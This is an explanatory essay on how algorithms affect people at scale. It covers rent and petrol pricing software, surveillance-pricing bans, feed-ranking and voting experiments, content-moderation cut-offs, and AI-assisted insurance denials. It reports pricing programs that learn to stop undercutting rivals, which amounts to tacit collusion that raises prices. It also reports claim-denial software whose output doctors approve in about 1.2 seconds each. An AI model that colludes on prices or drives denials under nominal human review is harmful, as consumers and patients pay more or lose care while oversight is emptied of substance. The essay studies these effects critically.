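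A RealPage spokeswoman complained that the Council had never contacted the company and called the report "riddled with flawed assumptions", according to Axios' *Landlords' expensive software drives up cost for Richmond renters* (2025). The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a think tank, opposed a proposed ban in Portland, Oregon, arguing that pricing software can make competitive markets more efficient and that high rents come mainly from a housing shortage. The Council agreed about the shortage and accepted that the software may help landlords respond to market conditions, but it did not try to measure that benefit. Its figure is therefore an estimate of what coordination cost tenants, and the software's net effect could be smaller.

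Landlords could reject the recommended rents, but the Justice Department alleged in its complaint that RealPage pushed them to turn on a setting that accepted recommendations automatically. It also alleged that landlords had to give a separate business reason for each floor plan whose recommendation they rejected. More careful review might not have helped much, since a manager can't tell from one recommendation whether competitors are getting similar advice.

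In November 2025, the Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement that would stop RealPage's software from using competitors' recent private data to recommend rents. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement would change the rule that produces the recommendations and leave individual rents to the landlords.

### Petrol stations that stop undercutting

Competing programs might keep prices high even if nobody designs them to. Suppose two petrol stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, so each earns €500. If one cuts its price by a cent and takes 3,000 litres of sales from the other, it will earn €720 that day. But if the other station matches the cut within minutes, hardly any drivers will switch, and both stations will earn about €450. A program that tries a few price cuts against a fast competitor may learn not to make them. Economists call this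 tacit collusion, because prices stay high without any agreement.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) looks for this in Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Since 2013, German stations have had to report their price changes to the authorities in real time. The government introduced this rule to help drivers find cheap petrol, but it also lets competing stations monitor one another perfectly.

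The researchers had the price records but did not know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in each station's pricing. They checked how often a station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and the local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

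Stations that adopt new software may also differ in other ways, such as having better managers. To deal with this, the researchers predicted whether a station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had. A brand's headquarters can make adoption cheaper for all its stations, and its decision to do so shouldn't depend on conditions at any one station.

Clark and Ershov report that adopting the software raised margins by about 15% on average. Stations with no local competitors gained nothing. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40%. This pattern is the best evidence that competition weakened. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations with no competitors should have gained too.

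*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports that in towns with two stations, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre when both adopted pricing programs. That is €1.60 for a driver who buys 50 litres. The increase began only about a year after both had adopted, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn. By then, a station was more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase.

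The evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred which stations had the software, and their estimates depend on how they did so. The 2021 version used a somewhat different test, counted about 30% of stations as adopters and found an average increase in margins of 9%. Nobody outside the industry knows whether neighbouring stations bought the same program. If they did, the case may be more like RealPage than like independent programs learning separately.

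Either way, the stations may not have broken any law. Clark and Ershov explain that competition authorities usually look for communication between companies, and that in most countries a company may adopt pricing software on its own initiative. One option they discuss is for authorities to test the software in simulated markets before companies use it and flag any program that punishes a competitor's price cuts. Such tests are possible because the pricing rule is written in code.

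### Buyers who pay less

Flexible prices also have benefits. A shop that marks down yoghurt on its last day sells food it would otherwise throw away, and a landlord who lowers the rent in a quiet month may fill an otherwise empty apartment. In Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), the retail analyst Neil Saunders distinguishes dynamic pricing, where the price changes over time but is the same for everyone, from personalised pricing, where people pay different prices for the same product at the same moment. Saunders considers changing prices quite reasonable for flights and taxi rides, since seats and drivers can run short, but expects shoppers to tolerate them less in ordinary shops, where goods are plentiful.

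Personalised prices can also help people. If a museum charges everyone $20, a student willing to pay only $12 stays at home. If it offers the student a $12 ticket, the student gets to visit and the museum earns more. The 2021 version of the petrol study cites two papers on who gains from personalised prices. Kehoe, Larsen and Pastorino found that personalised prices always increased total welfare, the combined gains of buyers and sellers, but that buyers as a group could gain or lose. Dubé and Misra found in experiments that personalised prices raised profits and that most consumers benefited.

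Under these findings, consumers as a whole could still lose if the minority who pay more lose more than the majority save. Economists who look at total welfare count the seller's profit as a benefit, while a regulator whose job is to protect consumers probably won't. People also disagree about which personal facts a seller may use. Few object to student discounts, but New York City's council cited a whistleblower from a large ride-hailing company who said its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way to get home.

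It isn't clear how often companies do this. Saunders thinks personalised pricing is not very widespread among mainstream retailers, though it is becoming more common. In October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

### Bans on surveillance pricing

Legislators have passed new laws without waiting for the answers. Most of these laws concern *surveillance pricing*, a critical name for personalised pricing based on data about the customer. EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing* lists bans in Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey and Seattle, whose law dates from October 2026. New Jersey also barred shops for a year from installing new electronic shelf labels, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026).

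New York City's council voted 44 to 5 on 12 November 2026 to ban any price that an algorithm sets at least partly from personal data in order to offer different customers different prices for the same goods or services. The city could fine a company up to $1,000 for each violation. Mayor Zohran Mamdani supports the ban, but on 4 December the New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) still listed the bill as awaiting his signature.

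New York State's legislature had passed a similar bill in June, as Campbell (2026) reported in *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by mid-November. Smalley (2026) writes in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that supporters fear she will use an unusual power to weaken the text even if it becomes law.

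The main objection to bans is that they will end discounts. NetChoice (2026), a trade association, told the council that the bill's definition would cover everyday personalised offers that make groceries cheaper. Uber's spokesperson argued that small restaurants with little money for marketing would find it harder to reach customers, according to Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*. The bill exempts "bona fide discounts", and its sponsor, Julie Menin, says it won't affect them. But it may be hard to tell a discount from a surcharge. A shop that wants to charge some people $5 and others $6 could set the official price at $6 and offer a selected group a dollar off.

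A milder approach is to require disclosure, as New York State has done since November 2025. Companies there must tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Groundwork Collaborative doubts that this helps shoppers much, because the notice leaves out which data the company used and whether the data raised or lowered the price. Customers therefore can't tell how much they have lost, if anything.

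A ban on the practice avoids this problem because no one has to show that a particular price did serious harm. The city would count violations by transaction, however small the overcharge. A company that used personal data to overcharge 10,000 shoppers by five cents each would gain $500 and could face fines of up to $10 million.

However, a ban that applies only when sellers use personal data to charge people different prices leaves out much of what researchers have measured. The retailer that adds five cents to every purchase treats all its customers alike. RealPage's software and the German petrol stations could raise prices without knowing anything about individual tenants or drivers. If Instacart's account of its random tests is accurate, the New York bill probably wouldn't have covered those either. A second bill, which the New York City Council (2026) announced in May, would prevent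 some increases that apply to everyone by stopping grocery shops from raising a price within a 24-hour period, though they could still raise it the next day.

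## Small shifts in what people are shown

Ranking software determines which posts, videos or search results people see first. A slightly different order rarely matters much to the person who sees it, but the same settings arrange the pages of millions of people at once. Researchers can easily count the clicks that a new order produces, but finding out whether it changes anyone's opinions or votes is much harder.

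### How a feed is ranked

The software first collects candidates, the items it could show. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes two feeds that users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between in 2023. The chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. The algorithmic feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and it orders posts differently.

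A typical system finds that order by estimating how likely the user is to respond to each candidate in various ways, multiplying each probability by a weight, and adding up the results. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.05, or 0.15. A political insult with a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.04 + 0.20, or 0.24, so it goes above the photo. If the company cuts the weight of a reply from 10 to 3, the photo scores 0.115 and the insult 0.10, so the photo moves to the top. By changing one number, without looking at either post, the company may have reordered the feeds of everyone who uses the service.

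In the last step, the software converts the scores into positions. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, point out that this step turns a continuous quantity into a discrete one. A small change in the scores has no effect if the order stays the same, but it can swap the first and second items for a great many people.

The top item gets the most attention partly because the software puts the best item there, so isolating the effect of position requires comparing the same item in two places. Hardt and colleagues cite a study that estimated this effect for search ads. An ad in the second slot got about 2.3 clicks per 100 appearances, and moving it to the first slot added about 0.5 clicks, an increase of 21%. Over a million appearances, that is 4,800 extra clicks for the same ad.

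### A voting reminder for 61 million people

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, almost every adult American who opened Facebook saw a reminder to vote. The reminder was part of an experiment that Bond, Fariss and colleagues ran with the company and reported in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012). About 60 million users saw a message with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, and photos of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the message without the photos, and 613,000 saw no message.

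The researchers matched 6.3 million of these users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with photos than among people who saw nothing. The message without photos had no measurable effect. Bond and colleagues estimated that the reminder brought 60,000 people to the polls directly and 280,000 more through their friends. *Facebook Boosts Voter Turnout* (Kiderra, 2012), the university's announcement, attributed about a third of a million additional votes to a single Facebook message.

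Multiplying 0.39% by 60 million gives about 234,000 votes, nearly four times the direct figure of 60,000. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference. The researchers counted only users they could match to a voting record, then divided by 0.40 because their records covered about 40% of the country's registered voters. Roughly 6.2 million matched users saw the photos, which gives 0.0039 × 6.2 million / 0.40, or about 60,000 votes. The method is cautious because it assumes that the reminder had no effect on people whose nickname or typing error prevented a match.

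However, the 0.39-point estimate had a standard error of 0.17, so the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.06 to 0.72 points, and the direct total anywhere from 9,000 to 110,000.

The 280,000 votes through friends are even less certain. Bond and colleagues estimated that each close friend who received the message raised a person's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points. When they reassigned the messages at random in a simulation, 95% of the results fell between −0.181 and 0.174, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. They then multiplied it by the number of close friends, which assumes that the tenth friend's message adds as much as the first. They could hardly check this, because 99% of users received some message and very few people had even two close friends who hadn't. They also acknowledge that their cutoff for close friends was arbitrary.

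Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. Turnout was 74.08% among people who could receive the reminders and 73.91% among those who could not, a difference that could easily have been chance. Adjusting for who had voted in 2010 raised the estimated difference to 0.24 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44. The same calculation as before gave 90,000 direct votes and 180,000 through friends. This result makes it more likely that such reminders work, but the confidence interval corresponds to a direct total of anywhere from about 11,000 to 160,000 votes.

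Whether a reminder could decide an election depends on who sees it as well as on how many extra people vote. Bond and colleagues note that George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes, but Facebook showed its message to supporters of every party. If 52% of the 340,000 extra voters had favoured one party and 48% the other, the first party would have gained a net total of only 13,600 votes nationwide. If Facebook had shown the same harmless message only to that party's supporters, there would have been about half as many extra votes, but the party would have gained all of them, some 177,000.

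### One positive word every five weeks

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment that changed the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users for a week in January 2012. The software left out between 10% and 90% of friends' posts containing a positive word for some users, and posts containing a negative word for others. Comparison groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in the users' own posts.

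Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. Hiding negative posts had opposite effects of about the same size. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. The paper argues that even the smallest is not negligible at Facebook's scale, because in early 2013 it would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

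The paper doesn't show this calculation, but the result is plausible. If users post a billion words a day, 0.04% of those words is 400,000. But participants wrote about 122 million words that week, or roughly 200 each, so a fall of 0.1 percentage points means the average person posted about one fewer positive word every five weeks.

Inferring feelings from words is harder. Kramer and his co-authors suggest that their findings matter for public health because emotions affect physical health, but they measured neither moods nor health. Some participants may have matched the tone of what they read. They reply that imitation can't explain why people who saw fewer negative posts also used more positive words. That is a fair point, but it still concerns words. A shift of 0.02 standard deviations can push many people past a cut-off, as with the test scores earlier, but there is no known cut-off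 for using positive words. The large total is therefore weak evidence that many people felt worse.

Facebook treated its users' acceptance of its data policy as consent to the experiment. In July 2014, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the company may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

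### Moving hostile posts up and down

Researchers can now rearrange a platform's feed without its cooperation, by using a browser extension that intercepts the page and reorders the posts before the user sees them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X during the 2024 US election campaign and reported it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published a later version of the paper in 2025.

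In the experiment, a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. These posts made up about 11% of participants' feeds before the experiment. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one group and inserted extra ones into the feeds of another. Each group had a comparison group whose feeds did not change.

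Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). In the 2024 preprint, which covers 1,256 people, those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Either effect could have been close to zero or more than 4 degrees. About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X. The researchers also found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on the site.

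The extension cut one group's exposure to hostile posts by 91% and raised the other's by only 23%, but the estimated effects were about the same size. If the true effects are also similar, one can't calculate the total effect by multiplying an effect per post by the number of posts. The margins of error are wide, though, so the true effects may differ more than the estimates do.

Piccardi and colleagues equate two degrees with about three years of growing hostility between Americans. This gives a sense of scale, but it compares a lasting change across a whole country with a change measured the day after a week's exposure. Participants who saw more hostile posts reported more anger and sadness while they scrolled, but their emotions did not differ significantly in the final survey. The researchers did not test how long the colder feelings towards the other party lasted. All the participants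 supported one of the two parties, used X on a computer, and had feeds in which at least 5% of the posts were political.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

Piccardi and colleagues tested a change they had designed, while Gauthier and colleagues studied X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier's team randomly assigned US users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who completed the study had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

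The feeds differed modestly in their politics. Out of every hundred posts, the algorithmic feed had about three more conservative posts, one more liberal post, six more posts from political activists, and 15 fewer from news organisations.

After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Across all the questions about policy and current events, their answers moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Their party loyalties and dislike of the other party did not change measurably. Among people who switched the algorithm off, none of these attitudes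 changed measurably.

Gauthier and colleagues think this happened because people kept following accounts that the algorithm had introduced to them. Those who switched it on were more likely to start following conservative activists. The researchers then looked at what these people would see in a chronological feed, which depends only on whom they follow. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. Someone who tries the algorithm and then turns it off will still see posts from those accounts.

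But people who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated than typical users, and they used X more for serious news. The researchers adjusted for these differences and got similar results, though they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. The shift in opinions also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

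### Why other experiments found nothing

During the 2020 US election campaign, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the change substantially altered the political content people saw and made them less active, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues mention a related experiment on posts from like-minded sources, which also found no effect on polarisation.

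These results could all be right. The Meta researchers switched the algorithm off for people who had been using it and found no effect, and Gauthier and colleagues found none when they did the same on X. The result was different when X users switched the algorithm on, and the accounts that people continue to follow could explain the difference.

The two kinds of test use different baselines. Switching the algorithm off shows how opinions would change if the company dropped its policy today. Measuring the effect the policy has already had requires knowing what the same people would think if they had never used the algorithm. If that effect persists after the algorithm is switched off, the first difference can be zero even when the second would be large. However, Gauthier and colleagues note that researchers still need to test what happens when people on other platforms switch an algorithm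 on.

A switch to chronological order also changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On X, it reduced posts from liberal activists and brought back posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the hostile posts, so they had a better chance of finding an effect on hostility. Even targeted changes can have inconsistent results, though. Piccardi and colleagues cite two earlier field experiments that showed people more content from the opposing political side. One reduced polarisation and the other increased it.

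The experiments also measured different attitudes. In a statement about the X study, the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues may shift quickly, while political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change. This would help explain why party loyalty did not change, but it can't be the only reason, because Piccardi and colleagues changed feelings towards the other party within a week. Differences between the platforms may matter too. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023, and an algorithm that promotes both sides equally might make some users more conservative and others more liberal, leaving the average unchanged.

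Experiments in which people leave a platform are consistent with the idea that the accounts people follow matter, since leaving also removes those accounts' posts. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced polarisation. In another, from 2020, leaving seemed to reduce support for Trump, although the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

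### What a platform could do

Each of these experiments measures the effect of one particular change. A regulator may also want to know how far a company could move people if it tried. Hardt and colleagues call this *performative power*, and define it as the largest average change in participants' behaviour that a firm could cause by an action open to it:

P = max over f in F of (1/N) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

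Here F is the set of actions open to the firm, such as the ranking rules it could adopt, and N is the number of participants. For each participant u, z(u) is what that person does now and z_f(u) is what they would do if the firm took action f. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, E averages over chance, and Σ adds up the results for all participants. (Strictly, the definition uses a supremum instead of a maximum, in case the firm can get ever closer to some value without reaching it.)

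Suppose four people watch 20, 30, 60 and 40 minutes of political video a day. One new ranking rule would add 4 minutes for each of them, an average change of 4. Another would change their times to 30, 40, 50 and 30 minutes. The total would stay at 150 because the increases and decreases cancel, but each person's time would change by 10 minutes, so the average change would be 10. If the company has only these two options, its performative power is the larger average, 10 minutes a day.

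The result depends on which actions and which behaviour are considered. Testing a single action gives a minimum, because the firm may have stronger ones. If users don't influence one another, then by this definition the 7.4-point change in views of Zelensky is a rough lower bound on X's power over that opinion among people like those who switched the algorithm on.

In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) apply the idea to traffic forecasts, where it measures how much a platform could alter traffic by changing the predictions it publishes. They add that the definition can also be used to quantify the effects of a firm's past conduct.

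In *Performative Power*'s theoretical model, a monopolist that can treat each user differently has the most power, while two competing firms whose services are perfect substitutes can have none. The paper also distinguishes power from harm. A search engine with no influence on where people clicked would be useless, so showing that a firm has power is not enough to show that it uses that power badly.

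Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power for online search. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that sometimes rearranged search results before the page appeared. Over five months, it recorded about 57,000 clicks, nearly all of them on Google. In Google's usual order, people clicked the first result 43% of the time. When the extension swapped that result with the second, people clicked it 24% of the time, or 44% less often. When the extension moved it down two places, they clicked it 63% less often.

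Whichever result was at the top got the most clicks on average. But Google's first choice got more clicks there than its replacements did, so relevance mattered as well as position. Together, a drop of one place and the presence of advertisements or shopping boxes reduced clicks on Google's first choice by 66%.

The experiment grew out of a competition case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for moving rival price-comparison services down its search results while giving its own service a prominent box. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagine a rival that gets 80% of its referrals from Google, with 70% of those coming while it is among the top two results. Assuming an average loss of 53% for those two positions, they calculate that Google could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the rival's traffic.

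The 30% depends on assumed figures, and the researchers recruited their participants personally, so the participants may not be typical. However, the Commission's decision reported a loss of similar size for a drop of two places in the United Kingdom. It is harder to know what would happen if Google made its results permanently worse. People might learn to look further down the page or use another search engine, which would reduce Google's power.

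Swapping two search results may delay the person searching by a few seconds, but the company that drops a place can lose almost half its clicks from that search. A consequence threshold based only on harm to the person searching will miss this loss, however large it becomes.

### Years of use, and people who don't use the platform

The experiments on X changed feeds for one week and for about seven weeks, but many people use such feeds for years. Multiplying the short-term effect isn't a sensible way to estimate the effect over years. If the opinions of people who switched on X's algorithm moved another 0.12 standard deviations every seven weeks, they would move about 0.9 in a year, which is hard to believe. Their opinions might instead stay where they were after seven weeks, or drift back as users got used to the posts or the news changed.

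Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that checking individual posts can't reveal such long-term effects, because every post may be acceptable while the range of posts a person sees stays narrow. They recommend observing the same people repeatedly. Repeated observation alone doesn't show what caused a change, though, since people also choose what to read according to their existing views. Averages can also mislead, because effects may differ between people. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better well-being for some and worse for others.

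Even a trial that kept some users on the old ranking rule for years would miss effects on people outside the platform. If a new rule changes which topics newspapers cover or how politicians speak, users under either rule will encounter the result, as will people who have never opened an account. The 2010 voting study measured effects on users' friends, but those friends were also Facebook users.

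People who write posts and make videos may also adapt to the ranking rule. Hardt and colleagues mention that video creators might change the length, type or description of their videos to get a better position. When researchers move a few thousand people to a chronological feed, the writers those people follow still have reason to write for the algorithm, which they would not have if the platform abolished the algorithm.

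To measure these wider effects, a platform could introduce a new ranking rule in some regions before others and survey everyone there, including people who don't use the platform. Outside researchers with a browser extension can't do this, because they can change only the feeds of people who install it. But the regions would still share national newspapers and politicians, so some of the effect would spread to regions that still had the old rule.

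## Rare errors in moderation and eligibility decisions

Moderation software, which looks for posts that break a platform's rules, can remove a post altogether, whereas a ranking system can move it down the page but still lets people find it. Similar software at a health insurer can block a payment or delay an operation. Most of these decisions may well be correct, but the software makes so many that even rare errors affect many people, some of whom lose something important.

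### Where to put the cut-off

This software usually gives each case a score, such as the estimated probability that a post breaks a rule. The company picks a cut-off and removes every post that scores above it. Because the scores are imperfect, the software will remove some harmless posts and leave some harmful ones up. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day, of which 100,000 are threats that its rules forbid. The software scores each post from 0 to 100, and the company is considering two cut-offs:

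| Cut-off | Threats removed | Threats missed | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 70,000 | 30,000 | 9,900 |
| 80 | 85,000 | 15,000 | 49,500 |

At a cut-off of 90, the software removes only 0.1% of harmless posts, but about one removal in eight is a mistake because harmless posts outnumber threats by 99 to 1. Lowering the cut-off to 80 catches another 15,000 threats but also removes another 39,600 harmless posts, or about 2.6 for each extra threat.

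The company can't determine by testing the software whether that is a good trade. It might be for death threats, but probably isn't for mild insults between friends. Better software would make fewer errors of both kinds, but someone would still have to choose a cut-off for it. That is a policy choice, and the people who review single posts don't make it. A reviewer who finds a wrongful removal can restore the post, but can't conclude from it that the cut-off is too low, since nearly any cut-off will produce some wrongful removals.

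### Millions of removals

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove or restrict something, and the European Commission collects these statements in a public database. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2024) analysed 156 million statements that large social networks submitted over two months, about 2.6 million a day, soon after the database opened in 2023. Platforms used automation to detect and decide most of these cases, although X reported using none. TikTok made more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X.

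A gap that wide probably reflects differences in what the companies moderate and report as well as in how their users behave. The database also can't provide an error rate, because each statement gives the platform's own reason for a decision, and nobody checks whether that reason was correct.

In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave a rare estimate of its moderation errors. It said that in December 2024 it removed millions of items a day, less than 1% of what people posted, and that one or two in ten of these removals may have been mistakes. That would be 100,000 to 200,000 mistakes per million removals. Those mistakes would be less than 0.2% of all posts, so Meta's accuracy can look excellent or poor depending on whether its errors are measured against posts or removals.

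Meta did not explain how it had arrived at the estimate, and it had a reason to stress wrongful removals, because it was announcing looser rules. One change raised the cut-off for billions of users at once, making the trade-off shown in the table. Meta said its software would need much more confidence before removing a post, and that it would wait for users to report less serious violations. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, acknowledged that the company would catch less harmful material as a result.

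### Single rulings or the whole system

*Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), by the legal scholar evelyn douek, argues that a platform makes its most important moderation choices before a moderator sees any particular post. These include what the software looks for, what happens to uncertain cases and how many reviewers work in each language. Appeals about single posts can leave all of these choices unchanged, so douek thinks it is wrong to picture moderation as a series of court cases, in which a moderator applies a rule to a post and an appeal corrects any mistake. An earlier article by douek, *Governing Online Speech* (2021), argued that because mistakes are unavoidable at this scale, platforms have to decide which kind they would rather make. Regulators should therefore examine how a platform designs its system, for instance by requiring it to publish a plan and report on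 the results.

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions, and users sent the board more than a million appeals in its first 15 months or so. The board issued 20 decisions in 2021 and overturned Meta in 14 of them. It chooses difficult and important cases, so that 70% is not an estimate of Meta's overall error rate. With so many appeals, the board can't correct errors one at a time, but its rulings can affect other posts if Meta changes a rule in response.

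The reply to Douek is that a system with a low average error rate can still do some people a serious injustice, for instance if its software misreads a dialect and removes the same person's posts every week. If a platform wrongly closes an account that someone uses to sell clothes, that person needs the account back, and a lower error rate next year won't help them. An appeal also lets people supply facts the software didn't have, such as that a post quoted a threat in order to report it.

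At a cut-off of 80, the imaginary platform wrongly removes 49,500 posts a day. If 10% of the people affected appeal and every appeal succeeds, it restores 4,950 of them. Raising the cut-off to 90 would prevent 39,600 wrongful removals but leave up 15,000 more threats. Appeals correct fewer errors, but they don't leave more threats up. A platform can use both approaches, and douek objects mainly to treating appeals as the chief way to hold platforms accountable. That objection seems right, since even a perfect appeals process corrects only the decisions that people appeal.

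### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In health insurance, a single error can cause much more harm than the loss of a post. Insurers also use software to sort claims, and the law or their own rules may require a doctor to approve a denial on medical grounds.

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a ProPublica investigation (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), described how the US insurer used software to select claims for denial. The software compared each test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flagged the claim if the pair wasn't on the company's list of acceptable matches. Company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

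Cigna said the software checked the billing codes of common, low-cost procedures so that doctors would get paid faster. It also said the check took place after treatment, so it never denied anyone care. The second point matters because a patient with an unexpected bill is usually better off than one who can't get an operation. But neither point explains how a doctor could assess a claim in 1.2 seconds. This process may satisfy a rule that requires only that a person make the final decision, even though the list of acceptable pairs has in effect decided the case.

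Raza, Gerke and Silcox write in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (2026) that reports of AI-assisted "blanket denials" have increased in recent years. According to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026), most insurers now use AI in some form but have consistently said they don't use it to deny requests for treatment.

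### Medicare's pilot

The US government is now testing a similar arrangement in Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Traditional Medicare rarely required doctors to get permission before treating a patient. In January 2026, it began requiring this permission, called prior authorization, for 13 kinds of service in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), applies to about 6.4 million people, according to *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026). The services include steroid injections for back pain, some back and neck surgery, and skin substitutes for wounds.

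The agency has reasons to want a check. KFF Health News reports that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700% in two years, which led a federal inspector to warn of fraud and waste. If Medicare approved everything, it would keep paying for treatments that don't help patients and may hurt them. The USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute, describes much the same trade-off that any cut-off involves. Prior authorization could steer patients away from unnecessary treatment, or it could delay or block treatment they need.

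A different private company handles the requests in each state. A doctor's office uploads the patient's records, and the software approves the request if it finds that they meet Medicare's criteria. Otherwise a clinician reviews it. Virtix Health, which runs the program in Washington, says in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that the software can approve requests but not deny them. Humata Health, which runs it in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that its software immediately approves 88% of requests when the records support approval. About 12% of the requests that should be approved therefore have to wait for a clinician.

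A person reviews every WISeR denial, so the program already has the safeguard that a consequence threshold would require. How well this works depends partly on how much the software's advice influences the reviewers and on what the companies gain from a denial. Medicare pays them a share of what it saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim, up to 20% according to Terzo. They lose the payment if the patient wins an appeal. A low score for accuracy and speed also reduces their pay, but only by 5% to 10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued Medicare for records about the program.

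Suppose a company earns 20% of the savings from the treatments it denies. If it wrongly denies 100 treatments that cost $1,000 each, it earns $20,000. If ten of the patients appeal and eight win, it gives up $1,600 and keeps $18,400. The company may still try to decide every case correctly, but it would lose little by being too strict.

EFF says two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, while Terzo, citing the same release, reports 5,944 denials by two companies. At least one of these figures is wrong unless they refer to different things. EFF also found that Virtix denied more requests than it approved during this period.

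In Texas, by contrast, about 62% of requests succeed on first submission and 84% after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. If these figures are comparable, the companies in Washington and Texas apply the same federal program very differently. Doctors in Washington may have sent weaker requests or less complete records, or the reviewers there may have been stricter. Ohio's company, Innovaccer, told Medicare about a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was.

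Medicare has intervened in companies' operations as a whole. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* reports that the agency sent warning letters to four of the six companies during the first three months. In one letter, Medicare told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions after several complaints from doctors. This supports the reply to Douek, since individual complaints helped reveal a possible problem with the system.

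Congress has debated whether to end the pilot. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a proposal to repeal it. A House committee had earlier voted to cut off its funding, but the temporary spending law that Congress passed left the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December 2026.

### Waiting and paperwork

A wrongful denial and a slow approval are different harms, so adding them together would be misleading. In Texas, about 38 of every 100 requests fail at first, and 22 of those succeed later. Those 22 patients get their treatment, but only after a longer wait and more work for them and their doctors. The other 16 may get nothing, though some of them probably asked for something they didn't need.

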